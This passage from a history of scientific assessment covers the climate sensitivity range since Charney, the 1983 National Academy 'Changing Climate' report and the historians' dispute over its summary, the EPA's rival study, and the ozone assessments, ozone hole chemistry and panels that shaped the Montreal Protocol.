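The history of the range gives this argument some support. Charney gave it at least an even chance of containing the true value. In 2013 the IPCC used the same numbers but called the range "likely", meaning a chance of at least two in three, so the claim had become stronger although the numbers were the same. The National Academies' 1982 review, *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, may also show how stability can come to count as evidence. Its introduction describes the problem's "stubborn refusal" to go away as significant in itself. That inference is reasonable when independent groups keep testing a result, but weaker when many of the same people do the testing. A joint range also hides how each member would have divided the odds. Researchers later put that question to experts individually.

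Physics could also have kept the range wide. Clouds were the main uncertainty in 1979, and Hansen writes that they still are 45 years later. The width of a range is also a poor measure of progress, because later assessors could have had much better reasons for the same numbers. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler, in an interview that Skeptical Science reprinted, rejects the idea that uncertainty has stayed the same since the 1970s, because scientists now understand much that Charney's group did not.

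Anchoring could explain why assessors were reluctant to move the ends of the range, but sound physics, not anchoring, explains why methods that Charney's group did not use also point to about 3°C. In 2021 the IPCC combined studies of individual feedbacks with the warming measured since the 19th century and evidence from ancient climates. It gave a best estimate of 3°C and narrowed the likely range to 2.5 to 4°C. Its very likely range, which has at least a 90% chance of containing the true value, was 2 to 5°C, so it still did not rule out values above Charney's upper limit.

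van der Sluijs (2010) later criticised the IPCC's pursuit of consensus for giving too little exposure to scientific and political dissent. On climate sensitivity, the dissenters of 1982 did get a public hearing, and their estimates of about a quarter of a degree are far below even the very likely range of 2021. In terms of the feedback formula, Charney's range corresponds to values of f from 0.2 to 0.73, and the likely range of 2021 to values from 0.52 to 0.70. Nearly all of the narrowing came from ruling out weak feedbacks.

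## The Changing Climate report and the dispute over its summary, 1980–1983

Charney's group had estimated how far the climate would eventually warm, but not how the warming would affect society. With President Carter's synthetic fuel programme before Congress, politicians wanted those effects assessed too. In January 1980 Carter's science adviser, Frank Press, asked the National Academy of Sciences whether it would study the economic and political effects of climate change. The Academy's Climate Research Board asked Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist, to lead a small panel. Its members included the oceanographer Revelle, the climate modeller Smagorinsky, Nierenberg of the Scripps Institution and the ecologist George Woodwell.

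Schelling's panel replied by letter that spring. It expected carbon dioxide to raise very divisive questions for every country, and nobody could yet answer most of them. But the panel was fairly calm about the delay, writing, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

### A charge that included society

In June 1980 Congress passed the Energy Security Act, which set up a corporation to promote synthetic fuel, with a goal of 2 million barrels a day by 1992. The act also gave the Academy three years to study how burning fossil fuels would change the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, and what "economic, physical, climatic and social effects" would follow. No earlier climate panel had received such a broad assignment.

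In September the board created the Carbon Dioxide Assessment Committee and formally appointed Nierenberg to chair it. His son and colleagues (Nierenberg et al.) later reconstructed the committee's work from its minutes and letters. They report that the board's chairman had already asked Nierenberg, a board member, in October 1979 to plan a broader study.

The committee included two economists, Schelling and William Nordhaus of Yale. Nordhaus had served on Carter's Council of Economic Advisers. Woodwell, who had helped found several environmental organisations, was also a member. Nierenberg supported Woodwell's participation because he thought marine chemists were underestimating the role of forests and soils.

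The committee met three times in late 1980, then nearly stopped for lack of money. The White House science office had supplied $250,000 and did not approve the rest until June 1981. According to the CO2 Newsletter, the original budget had been between $730,000 and $1.25 million, and the government cut it to $600,000.

*Changing Climate* (1983), a National Research Council report of nearly 500 pages, had to cover everything from coal prices to Antarctic ice, so its committee gave each subject to specialists. Charney's group had addressed a single physical question that all nine members could discuss.

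| Subject | Main authors | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Future emissions | Nordhaus and Gary Yohe | Carbon dioxide probably reaches 600 parts per million after 2050 |
| Carbon cycle | P. G. Brewer, Leonard Machta, Woodwell and Revelle, in separate parts | Land releases about 2 gigatons of carbon a year |
| Climate models | Smagorinsky's panel | Doubled carbon dioxide warms the world by 1.5 to 4.5°C |
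| Detection | A panel under Gunter Weller | Temperature records do not yet confirm warming from carbon dioxide |
| Farming | Paul Waggoner | Little harm to US farming in the near future, except perhaps less water for irrigation |
| Sea level | Revelle | A rise of about 70 centimetres in 100 years |
| Society and policy | Schelling | Forecasts over such long periods are highly uncertain |

In the preface, Nierenberg wrote that the members could not judge or endorse the details of every chapter as a group. They jointly endorsed only the synthesis. A member who disagreed with a colleague's chapter could therefore let it stand, but all the members had to agree on the synthesis.

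### Odds for the year of doubling

Charney's group had assumed that carbon dioxide would double. In *Future Paths of Energy and Carbon Dioxide Emissions*, the economists Nordhaus and Yohe (1983) estimated when that would happen. They built a simple model of the world economy in which fossil fuel becomes expensive as it grows scarce, and people switch to other energy or use less. They gave low, medium and high values to each of ten uncertain inputs, such as population growth and the cost of extracting fuel, and ran up to 1,000 of the 59,049 possible combinations.

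They first measured how uncertain each input was by the spread of published forecasts. They then widened some of the spreads by nearly half, because analysts tend to cluster around the current consensus. They used their own judgement where there was little published disagreement, and warned that a more thorough study might give quite different spreads.

Nordhaus and Yohe defined a doubling of carbon dioxide as 600 parts per million. Their model's median date for reaching that level was 2065, with one chance in four of reaching it before 2050 and one in four of not reaching it until after 2100. The model gave one chance in 20 of doubling before 2035. Earlier forecasters had commonly arrived at about that date by assuming that fossil fuel use would grow by 4.3% a year.

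Their result depended most on how easily other energy sources could replace fossil fuels. The total amount of fuel in the ground, which people had discussed far more, had little effect on it. How easily fuels can be replaced is an economic question, so the economists had a large influence on the physical forecast before anyone wrote about policy.

### Carbon from the land

The clearest scientific disagreement on the committee was about forests. Clearing a forest releases much of the carbon in its trees and soil. Woodwell estimated that the land was releasing 1.8 to 4.7 billion tonnes of carbon a year, mostly because of deforestation. Brewer, Machta and others thought his estimate was too high and that the land might even be absorbing carbon.

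They objected because Woodwell's figure made the carbon budget hard to balance. Suppose that fossil fuels release 5 gigatons of carbon a year, roughly the rate in 1980, and the air gains 3. The land and ocean must be absorbing the other 2. But if the land is releasing 4.7 gigatons, the ocean has to absorb 6.7, and nobody could explain how it took up so much. Woodwell's figure also had an odd implication for policy. If that much carbon was leaving the air, a smaller share of future emissions would stay there, so carbon dioxide would rise more slowly for a given amount of fuel use and deforestation.

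At a meeting in April 1982, Nierenberg looked for something both sides could accept. He suggested the committee say that replanting forests would make an enormous difference, even though nobody knew whether the land was gaining or losing carbon overall. Woodwell agreed. The published report put the carbon release at about 2 gigatons and called this the most that models of the air and ocean could accommodate.

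The printed figure was near the bottom of Woodwell's range and at the top of what his critics' models allowed. A reader could easily have taken it for a best estimate. According to Nierenberg and colleagues, later IPCC figures showed the land absorbing more carbon than it released in the 1980s, so even the compromise had the direction of the flow wrong. Woodwell eventually conceded he was wrong.

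### How fast could the ice sheet go?

The West Antarctic ice sheet rests largely on rock below sea level, so scientists worried that a warmer ocean might make it collapse. In early 1982 Revelle chaired a two-day workshop on the subject at Scripps, with experts from around the country. He told them that people could probably adapt to a collapse over several hundred years, but a large rise in sea level within a century could be a real problem.

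The participants tried to estimate how fast the ice sheet could physically collapse. Even assuming "the most rapid conceivable ice movements", they judged it highly unlikely that the ice sheet could disappear in less than 200 years, and thought it might take about 1,000. John Perry, the committee's executive secretary, recorded this conclusion in his notes.

Revelle's chapter forecast that the sea would probably rise about 70 centimetres over the next 100 years, well below earlier estimates of 144 to 217 centimetres. But he added that it might well rise much faster in the following centuries because of events in Antarctica. Whether the forecast was reassuring depended on how much a reader cared about the 22nd century and beyond. The experts at the workshop could answer Revelle's question about speed, but they had no special expertise in how much anyone should care about those later centuries.

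### Writing and reviewing the synthesis

In the spring of 1983 Jesse Ausubel, who was assisting the committee, drafted the synthesis, and Nierenberg edited it. The committee spent two days on it in March and sent the report for review in April. The synthesis was 90 pages, too long to quote easily, so the report also had an executive summary of 21 numbered paragraphs. The New York Times printed that summary almost word for word the day after publication, so many people read only a condensed version of the synthesis.

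The committee asked 16 outside scientists and the members of the Academy's board on atmospheric science for comments. Most reviewers thought the synthesis clear and balanced. Two outside reviewers objected strongly, for opposite reasons. One thought the committee had missed a chance to correct extreme predictions in the press and in Congress, since its chapters found no near-term disaster for farming, water or coasts. The other, Alvin Weinberg, a leading advocate of nuclear power, complained that the report gave an impression of "let's cool it" and wanted it to recommend nuclear energy prominently.

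Published in October 1983, *Changing Climate* called for more research, including on alternative fuels, and for "concern, but not panic". It recommended no immediate change in the use of fossil fuels. In the executive summary, however, the members said they were "deeply concerned" and added, "We may get into trouble in ways that we have barely imagined."

The summary also included a statement, later disputed, that temperature records made the lower end of the 1.5 to 4.5°C range more probable. The statement drew on two separate parts of the report. Weller's panel had compared past warming with the growth of carbon dioxide. Warming depends on the number of doublings, log₂(C ÷ C₀), where C is the current concentration and C₀ is the preindustrial one. If C₀ was 300 parts per million, the increase to about 340 in the early 1980s was 18% of a doubling. If C₀ was 265, the low value that Machta thought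 possible, it was 36%, and the same observed warming would imply half the climate sensitivity.

Weller's panel concluded that sensitivity might be as high as 4.5°C if the starting value was near 300, but had to be below about 3°C if the starting value was well under 300 and nothing else had affected the temperature. The chapters therefore supported the summary's statement only if readers accepted a low starting value and ignored other influences. The statement now looks weaker because later evidence has mostly ruled out low sensitivities.

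### The Environmental Protection Agency's report

Two days before *Changing Climate* came out, the Environmental Protection Agency released its own study, *Can we delay a greenhouse warming* (1983). It tested whether policies to limit fossil fuels could postpone warming over the next 120 years and whether those policies were economically and politically feasible.

| | Academy | Environmental Protection Agency |
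|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide doubles | About 2065 to 2070 | About 2060 |
| Warming | 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling, lower end more probable | 2°C by about 2040, more than 5°C by 2100 |
| Sea-level rise | About 70 cm in 100 years | 48 to 380 cm by 2100 |
| Immediate limits on fossil fuels | Not recommended | No effective policy judged feasible |

Nierenberg and colleagues describe the agency's projections as much higher throughout, but in the figures they quote, the two doubling dates were at most about ten years apart, and the Academy's sea-level estimate was near the bottom of the agency's range. The agency assumed a somewhat higher climate sensitivity and also counted gases such as methane and nitrous oxide. A scientist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory stressed the contribution of these gases in a conference comment, also titled *Can we delay a greenhouse warming*.

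Those gases partly explain why limits on fuel looked so ineffective, since a ban on coal does little to reduce methane from other sources. The agency calculated that banning coal and shale oil starting in 2000 would reduce the warming expected by 2100 from about 5°C to 3.5°C, but it considered a ban unrealistic and recommended faster research on adapting to a warmer climate. Many people concluded that little could be done to delay the warming, but the Oak Ridge scientist disputed that interpretation. *Changing Climate* suggested that controlling the other gases might be an easier place to start.

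Reagan administration officials called the agency's report "unnecessarily alarmist" and presented the Academy's report as sounder, according to Gizmodo, which later interviewed the agency report's main author, Stephen Seidel. Smagorinsky also accused the agency of being "hell-bent on coming up with spectacular numbers". The public saw one report as alarming and the other as calm, although neither recommended immediate restrictions on fossil fuels.

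### Two accounts of the same committee

In *From Chicken Little to Dr. Pangloss* (2008), Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell argued that by 1980 scientists had been moving towards a consensus for limiting carbon dioxide, and that Nierenberg used the synthesis to challenge it. In their account, he thought people would easily adapt, played down the physical scientists' concerns and relied on the two economists. They saw the choice of chairman and the tone of the summary as partly political. They also argued that the synthesis took the most optimistic view wherever the chapters were uncertain.

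Nicolas Nierenberg, Walter Tschinkel and Victoria Tschinkel replied in the same journal in 2010. They argued that the synthesis followed the chapters, that all the members endorsed it, and that there had been no consensus for action that it could have overridden. Nierenberg's interest in his father's reputation is a reason to check how he uses the evidence, but it doesn't make the documents he cites less relevant.

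The dates favour the family's account of how the chairman was chosen. The board first asked Nierenberg to lead the work a year before Reagan's election and formally appointed him two months before it. The presence of economists doesn't need a political explanation either, because Congress had asked about economic effects and Schelling had just led a study of them.

The 2008 paper also seems to have misread some of its evidence about Nierenberg's attitude. It quoted him as writing that carbon dioxide was "not particularly different" from other disturbances that people had dealt with. According to the reply, he was writing about the difficulty of forecasting, not the harm from warming. The paper also said that, at an early meeting, the rest of the committee rejected a theory about ocean circulation that he had raised. But the minutes attribute the objection to Nierenberg, who called the theory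 speculative.

The claim of a consensus for action is weak too. Neither the JASON report nor Charney's had recommended action, and participants at an international meeting in Villach, Austria, had judged a plan to control carbon dioxide premature. Some scientists did want restraint. Woodwell had told the Department of Energy in October 1979 that there was very little basis for any policy that made the problem worse. He was also on the panel that issued Schelling's letter a few months later, so his position is hard to fit into either account.

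The family's case is less complete on the economists' influence. In their reply, they point out that the first 13 of the executive summary's 21 paragraphs are scientific. But two of those 13 summarise Nordhaus and Yohe's chapter, and counting paragraphs cannot show which ideas shaped the whole. Ausubel, who drafted the synthesis, had helped Nordhaus with the emissions model, written a survey with him and reported to the committee on the progress of Schelling's chapter. The economists' outlook could plausibly have entered the text through him without any interference by Nierenberg, though these ties do not prove that Ausubel favoured the economists.

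The reply also argues that the chapters could not have contradicted each other, because each kept to its own subject and drew no general conclusions. This helps to answer the charge that the scientists and economists were split. It also means that whoever wrote the synthesis had to judge how worried to be overall, and could not simply take that judgement from the chapters.

The two sides also sometimes compared different texts. Oreskes and her co-authors complained that the synthesis left out Revelle's warning about Antarctica, but the passage they cited was in the executive summary. The family replied that the 90-page synthesis gave the ice sheet a full page. That answers the complaint about the synthesis, but not about the shorter text that the newspaper printed.

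### What the records leave open

The best evidence that the members agreed is the preface, which reported "no major dissents", and the minutes, which show no particular struggle over the conclusions. Perry told Oreskes in 2007 that he would never have let the report go forward if a member had explicitly objected. He also remembered no bitter complaints about Nierenberg's caution on immediate policy. By contrast, members of the acid rain panel that Nierenberg chaired did complain about the summary.

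This is good evidence that nobody refused to sign, but weaker evidence that everyone would have chosen the same emphasis. Nierenberg wrote the preface, Perry was defending a report he had helped to produce, and minutes rarely record unspoken doubts. A member who found the summary too calm might also have accepted it because his own chapter was in the volume under his name.

Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the exact draft that went to the reviewers or the committee's written response to them. They found that the text changed substantially between the surviving drafts and the published version, but they could not tell which changes came from reviewers' comments. They describe no later meeting at which the members went through the revised synthesis together. The 2008 paper concluded from the absence of a reply to Weinberg's review that the committee had ignored it, but the archives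 contain no reply to any of the reviewers.

### Agreeing on the warming but not on the danger

Much of this dispute comes from using the word "consensus" for two kinds of agreement. By 1980 most of the scientists involved thought that more carbon dioxide would probably make the world significantly warmer, but they had not agreed on how serious that was. Revelle, who had warned about carbon dioxide for years, told the board in 1982 that it was likely to benefit rain-fed farming. He was more worried about irrigation and extreme weather.

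Two people could accept every number in *Changing Climate* and still disagree about the danger, because it also depends on how well people can adapt, how much the alternatives to fossil fuels cost, how much weight unlikely outcomes deserve, and what the present generation owes to later ones. Economists know something about the costs, and ecologists about the damage that prices leave out, but no measurement can settle the questions about unlikely outcomes and later generations. A committee with more ecologists and no economists might have written a more worried summary of the same chapters.

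Schelling's belief that people could learn faster than the problem developed was a judgement of this kind, although it sounded like a forecast. Nordhaus and Yohe's distribution partly supported this belief, because it gave a three in four chance that doubling was at least 67 years away. But learning helps only if action can still work afterwards. The oceans delay warming, as Charney's group had pointed out, so action could by then come too late, and energy systems also take decades to replace. *Changing Climate* recommended research to create better options, an approach that depended heavily on whether governments would pay for the research and then use the results.

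## How ozone scientists merged their assessments, 1981–1989

Around 1980 at least six bodies assessed the ozone layer within about two years, including NASA, the US Academy, the British government, the European Commission and two UN agencies. Their calculations were often compatible, as Guy Brasseur had found, but their headline figures and stated doubts differed. A government or manufacturer could therefore pick the report that suited it and treat the differences as a sign that nobody knew the answer. Governments had been choosing among ozone reports in this way for years by October 1983, when American officials had two new climate reports to choose from and praised the calmer one.

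Robert Watson, a British-born chemist at NASA, wanted a single assessment that no country could dismiss as another country's work. Adrian Tuck, a British government scientist, told Watson he was unable to join a NASA project but could join an international one. Watson brought in the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN agency for weather and climate, as a co-sponsor. More than 100 scientists contributed to the resulting assessment, *The Stratosphere 1981*. It forecast an ozone loss of up to about 15% by the middle of the 21st century if emissions continued unabated, according to Ravishankara, Newman and colleagues.

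Three of the four sponsors were US agencies, and the Academy went on publishing its own reports, so at first the new document was just one more assessment. Interest was also fading. By 1984 most scientists expected an ozone loss of only 2 to 4%, and CFCs had become a "non-issue", according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). Manufacturers stopped researching substitutes, which Watson later thought had set the work back by possibly a decade.

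### Eleven countries and one report

The next attempt, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) report *Atmospheric Ozone 1985*, was much larger, filling three volumes and more than 1,000 pages. Its seven sponsors were NASA, two other US agencies, WMO, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), the European Commission and the West German research ministry. About 150 scientists from 11 countries took part, including people who had written or compared the earlier rival reports. The 22-member panel that prepared the opening chapter, *Introduction and Science Summary*, included Brasseur, Harold Johnston, Mario Molina and Harold Schiff, who had led the Academy's 1979 study.

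The organisers settled the scope at a workshop in West Germany in June 1984 and chose a chair for each chapter that autumn. The chapter groups then held more than 30 small meetings. In July 1985, 32 people spent a week in the Swiss village of Les Diablerets reviewing the drafts. Nineteen were chapter chairs, eight were senior scientists invited as reviewers, and five represented sponsors. The chairs could catch contradictions between chapters, but the review was less independent than the one 16 outside scientists had given *Changing Climate*.

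Watson said the sponsors could suggest names but could not choose the authors or reviewers, and no agency could censor the text. He kept quiet about regulation while he was running the assessment because he thought nobody would trust a chairman who had taken sides. But when Senator John Chafee asked for his opinion at a hearing in 1985, Watson recommended at least a freeze on CFCs and perhaps a 20% cut.

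Oppenheimer, Oreskes and colleagues found in *Discerning Experts* that the organisers of ozone assessments had left out some leading scientists who had campaigned publicly, including Sherwood Rowland, because they feared the results would look biased. This may have made the reports more credible to sceptical governments, but it also excluded some of the people who knew the subject best. Brazil was the only developing country represented, and nobody came from the Soviet Union. The contributors could not fully explain why CFC-12 was increasing so fast in the atmosphere, and they lacked good information about Soviet and East European emissions.

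### A forecast that depended on growth

The report had 15 chapters. The first was an introduction, and the next group covered the chemistry of the stratosphere, the sources of the gases, the lower atmosphere, the movement of air, and radiation. Four more compared measurements with models, and the last four covered the models, their predictions, trends in ozone, and climate. For the chapter on predictions, contributors ran a common set of scenarios through several models rather than simply collecting published forecasts, because each modeller had used different assumptions.

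| Scenario | Single-column models | Models with latitude |
|---|---|---|
| CFC releases stay at the 1980 rate | 5 to 8% loss | About 9% loss |
| CFC releases about 20% below current levels; methane doubles and nitrous oxide rises by a fifth | About 3% loss | 4% loss |
| As above, and carbon dioxide also doubles | From a 0.1% gain to a 3.5% loss | Not given |
| CFC releases grow by up to 1.5% a year for 70 years; other gases keep rising | Less than 3% change | Not given |
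| CFC releases grow by 3% a year for 70 years; other gases keep rising | 10% loss, still accelerating | Not given |

The first three rows give the eventual loss. The last two show why growth mattered. After 70 years, annual releases are 2.8 times as large if they grow at 1.5% a year, but almost eight times as large at 3%. Other gases could mask the effect of moderate releases, but not of rapidly growing ones.

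The uncertainty remained large. In one test, modellers ran the calculation many times with rate coefficients drawn at random from their error ranges. For constant releases, the average ozone loss was 5.7%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 percentage points, so the range within one standard deviation ran from almost no loss to 11%. The distribution had a long tail towards larger losses. The models also calculated 30 to 50% too little ozone above about 35 kilometres, for unknown reasons, and the contributors acknowledged that this limited their confidence in the forecasts.

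They were much surer of other points. In every model, continued releases at the 1980 rate would destroy about 40% or more of the ozone at an altitude of 40 kilometres. CFC-11 and CFC-12 stayed in the air for roughly 75 and 110 years, and their concentrations were rising by about 5% a year. Scientists had also detected chlorine nitrate in the stratosphere, as the Academy had assumed they would when it made its 1976 estimate.

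Anyone could use the lifetimes and growth rates to work out how far releases had to fall to stop CFCs from accumulating, even without knowing how much ozone the chlorine would destroy. If CFC-12 lasts 110 years, the air loses about 0.9% of it each year. For the amount to grow by 5% a year anyway, annual releases must equal about 5.9% of what is already there. To stop the growth, releases would have to fall from 5.9% to 0.9%, a cut of about 85%. The same calculation for CFC-11 gives 79%. If governments only froze releases, the gases would go on accumulating for decades.

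### A hole that no model had predicted

In May 1985, two months before the review at Les Diablerets, scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over Antarctica was being depleted each spring. According to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*, the British scientists had monitored ozone since 1957–58 and found that spring values at two stations had been falling since the mid-1970s. By 1984 the spring level over one of them, Halley, was about 40% below its earlier level. A NASA satellite had also recorded very low values, but the processing software had flagged them as suspect.

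No model had predicted a loss like this. Models that included latitude predicted that constant releases would eventually reduce polar ozone by about 14%, with chlorine having its strongest effect at around 40 kilometres. The actual loss was already much larger and was below about 20 kilometres.

The new assessment contained little about Antarctic ozone loss. One item in a list in its summary mentioned a "considerable decrease" in Antarctic spring ozone and noted that scientists were still analysing it. Elsewhere the contributors reported that nobody had identified any significant new catalytic cycle since the previous assessment. They considered reactions on particle surfaces important in the lower atmosphere, but only a special topic in the stratosphere. One hint of a problem with the theory was that it did not match winter measurements of nitric acid at high latitudes.

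The failure to predict the Antarctic ozone hole was the clearest case of structural uncertainty in the ozone forecasts. Randomly varying the rate coefficients could not have revealed the hole, because the models lacked the reactions that mattered most over Antarctica, which 150 experts had not found.

### Chlorine, wind or the sun

Scientists soon had three explanations. Some meteorologists thought the movement of air had changed. If air over Antarctica had begun to rise in spring, ozone-poor air from below would push the ozone-rich air aside, and ozone levels there would fall without any ozone being destroyed.

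Another group blamed the sun, which had been very active around 1980. Solar activity creates nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere. These could sink during the polar night and destroy ozone when sunlight returned. Johnston had feared that supersonic aircraft would destroy ozone through the same cycle.

The British team suspected chlorine, but the familiar chlorine cycle could not explain the hole. It needs single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at 15 to 20 kilometres under the weak polar sun. Chemists, including Rowland and Molina, helped work out a different route. In the Antarctic winter the stratosphere becomes so cold that thin clouds form, and two harmless chlorine compounds react on the cloud particles:

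HCl + ClONO2 → Cl2 + HNO3

The nitric acid stays in the particles. When the sun returns, it splits the Cl2 into chlorine atoms, which destroy ozone without needing any free oxygen atoms:

2Cl + 2O3 → 2ClO + 2O2

ClO + ClO → Cl2O2

Cl2O2 + sunlight → 2Cl + O2

Together, these steps turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules and leave the chlorine free to repeat the process. The rate of the middle step is k × [ClO]², so a hundredfold increase in chlorine monoxide makes that step 10,000 times faster. The cycle hardly matters in normal air, but it can therefore become dominant once the clouds have released the chlorine.

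In 1986 an expedition led by the American chemist Susan Solomon took measurements from the ground at McMurdo Station in Antarctica. The measurements suggested that chlorine was causing the ozone hole but were not conclusive. In August and September 1987, NASA flew two research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile, one of which entered the hole at an altitude of about 18 kilometres. European scientists joined the Americans because Watson thought a global problem needed international research as well as an international assessment.

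| Explanation | What it predicted inside the hole | What the instruments found |
|---|---|---|
| Rising air | Plenty of nitrous oxide, which comes from near the ground | Little nitrous oxide, a sign that the air had sunk |
| Solar activity | Extra nitrogen oxides | Very low nitrogen oxides |
| Chlorine chemistry | Chlorine monoxide far above normal | More than 100 times the usual amount at that height |

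The overlap between high chlorine monoxide and low ozone could have been a coincidence, since the air inside the hole differs from the air outside in many ways. The order of events was more convincing evidence that chlorine was destroying the ozone. In late August the aircraft crossed into air with very high chlorine monoxide where most of the ozone was still present. By mid-September the ozone in the same region had dropped sharply. The meteorologists had been partly right, but the winds' role was to keep a mass of very cold air isolated through the winter, which created the conditions in which chlorine could destroy the ozone.

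### A treaty before the answer

Governments acted before these results were in. They had signed a general convention on the ozone layer in Vienna in March 1985, in which they promised to cooperate but set no limits on CFCs. On 16 September 1987, while the aircraft were still flying, they adopted the Montreal Protocol. It froze consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then required cuts reaching 50% by about the end of the century.

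| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1985 | Governments sign the Vienna Convention |
| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole |
| Late 1985 | *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* goes to the printers |
| October 1986 | NASA and its partners form the Ozone Trends Panel |
| August–September 1987 | Aircraft fly into the ozone hole |
| 16 September 1987 | Governments adopt the Montreal Protocol |
| End of September 1987 | Scientists announce the first aircraft results |
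| March 1988 | The Ozone Trends Panel announces its findings |
| 1989 | The Protocol takes effect, and its expert panels report for the first time |

Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, told a Senate committee that the negotiators had treated the ozone hole as an anomaly. Benedick (2005) explained that it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. The negotiators also had no confirmed evidence of ozone loss over populated latitudes. Watson had urged the Americans to argue their case as if there were no hole. He feared that the case for the treaty would collapse if governments based it on the hole and the cause proved to be natural.

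Edward Parson, a scholar of environmental policy, argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that authoritative assessments were crucial to this agreement. He says an assessment could change what governments and companies did even when its claims were already well known and verified. Such assessments limited the positions that people could defend in negotiations, although scientists had not removed the uncertainty.

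Industry's behaviour fits his argument. In September 1986, months after *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* appeared, the main American alliance of CFC producers and users said for the first time that it could accept an international limit on growth. The report had found that fast growth was dangerous and that moderate growth might not be. It did not support unlimited expansion, and there was no rival international assessment to contradict it. But the companies also feared that the United States would regulate on its own and leave them at a disadvantage, so the timing does not prove that the assessment changed their minds.

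The size of the cut is harder to trace to the science. American negotiators first sought an eventual reduction of up to 95%, while the European Community preferred to limit production capacity. The 50% cut was a compromise, well short of the 79 to 85% needed to stop the gases accumulating. A modelling paper UNEP gave the negotiators warned that every control strategy it covered would still lead to some ozone loss, and that the choice of scenario was the largest uncertainty. It estimated that a true global freeze would keep the loss below 2% by 2050. The models behind that estimate did not include the reactions on polar clouds.

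Other scholars give more weight to people and circumstances. *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (online 2009) credits an "epistemic community", a network of atmospheric scientists and like-minded officials who gathered evidence and pressed governments and manufacturers to act. Rowlands, in *International Regime Formation*, a thesis on ozone and global warming, finds three preconditions and four catalysts for such agreements rather than a single cause. These accounts are compatible with Parson's, because members of the network needed a text that their opponents would also accept. The ozone hole may also have had some influence. Watson thought it made no formal difference to the American position but mattered to the Europeans, who had seen his satellite pictures.

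WMO makes a stronger claim, that its assessments were the basis for negotiating both treaties. For the Vienna Convention, this can be true only of the earlier reports, because governments signed it before the 1985 drafts went to review. For the Montreal Protocol, the evidence supports a limited version of Parson's argument. The assessment made it difficult to argue for doing nothing, but governments decided how much to do on political grounds.

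### The Ozone Trends Panel

Besides the ozone hole, a second alarming claim in 1985 was that ozone was falling all over the world. A NASA team had used satellite data to calculate a loss of about 1% a year since 1979, and of about 3% a year near an altitude of 50 kilometres. But *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* had found little sign of a global trend in ground-based measurements between 1970 and 1983.

In October 1986 NASA, WMO, UNEP and two other US agencies set up a panel under Watson to find out who was right. According to the Ozone Trends Panel's *Introduction*, its more than 100 scientists reanalysed nearly all the ground and satellite data rather than only reviewing published papers, and applied the same kind of error analysis to every record of how ozone varied with height. This time Rowland was a member. So was Mack McFarland of Du Pont, the largest CFC manufacturer, who was still representing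 the company at a Climate Change Science Program (2007) workshop on ozone two decades later. If the panel found a loss, one of Du Pont's own scientists would have taken part in the assessment.

The satellite result depended on a small metal plate that darkened over the years. The instruments measured ozone by comparing ultraviolet light scattered back from the atmosphere with sunlight reflected off the plate. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet, so a brighter atmosphere means less ozone. If analysts allowed for too little darkening of the plate, they underestimated the sunlight, so the atmosphere looked too bright in comparison and the calculated ozone drifted downwards.

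The panel concluded that the NASA team's assumptions about the plate were unjustified. The satellite data alone could not show how fast the plate had darkened, so the panel corrected them against ground instruments that had measured nearly the same air at nearly the same time. The corrected data showed a global ozone loss of about 2 to 3% from late 1978 to late 1985, compared with the 7% implied by the original claim. Declining solar activity could account for 0.7 to 2 percentage points of this loss, leaving a human share of between 0 and 2.3 points.

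The ground stations gave stronger evidence. Earlier analysts had mostly looked for a single trend covering the whole year and the whole globe, which dilutes any loss confined to one season or region. Rowland pressed the panel to separate the data by latitude and season. He had worked on the northern records with his student Neil Harris, whom the historian Brysse later interviewed (*Neil Harris*, 2009). After allowing for the solar cycle and a natural two-year wind pattern, the panel found that ozone between 30 and 64 degrees north had fallen by 1.7 to 3.0% from 1969 to 1986, and by 2.3 to 6.2% in winter. Models had predicted a winter loss of only 0.8 to 2.0%, about a third as much.

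The panel thought the northern loss might be due "wholly, or in part" to CFCs and other gases, and it considered the data from the tropics and most of the southern hemisphere too poor to show a trend. It was much firmer about Antarctica, where spring ozone had fallen by more than half, and by up to 95% at altitudes of 15 to 20 kilometres. The panel held man-made chlorine primarily responsible for that loss. Its report contradicted both people who had exaggerated the global loss and people who had seen none, which probably made its main finding more credible.

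In early March 1988, Du Pont's chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. The panel announced its findings on 15 March, and on 24 March the company said it would stop making CFCs. It had promised in the 1970s to do so if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. Du Pont also expected to sell substitutes, so it had less to lose than a company without them. But the panel's findings, rather than this commercial motive, explain why the company changed its position within three weeks.

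### Experts on a schedule

The Protocol's negotiators expected the science to change, so they agreed that governments would review the controls in 1990 and at least every four years after that. At least a year before each review, governments had to convene panels of experts, who then had a year to report. *Eliminating Chlorofluorocarbons* (2003), a chapter of Parson's book, describes these panels as central to the treaty's ability to adapt. They became useful almost at once, because scientists resolved both alarms of 1985 only after the treaty was signed, and the 50% cut already looked too weak.

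In 1989 four panels wrote separate reports, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The science panel continued the series that Watson had started, and NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, lists its report as the next after the Trends Panel's. UNEP's *Draft Synthesis Report* (1989) went to a working group of the treaty's member governments, which met in Nairobi that August to merge the four reports into one text and recommend amendments. The draft set out several options, from keeping the existing controls to phasing out CFCs. This arrangement kept the scientific findings separate from the choice of policy, although anyone who read only the synthesis was relying on a text that government delegates had negotiated.

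The technology panel also broke a deadlock over how far CFC use could be cut. Earlier studies by Rand, a research institute, and the National Academy of Sciences had estimated the most the United States could reduce its use at any price, at 25% and 50% respectively. According to *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, in Issues in Science and Technology, supporters of deeper cuts lacked the technical authority to challenge industry's claims that such cuts would be difficult, costly and dangerous. Engineers from the companies that used CFCs could tell a factory how to clean circuit boards without them, which atmospheric chemists could not do, and they had good reason to look for alternatives once the treaty threatened their supplies.

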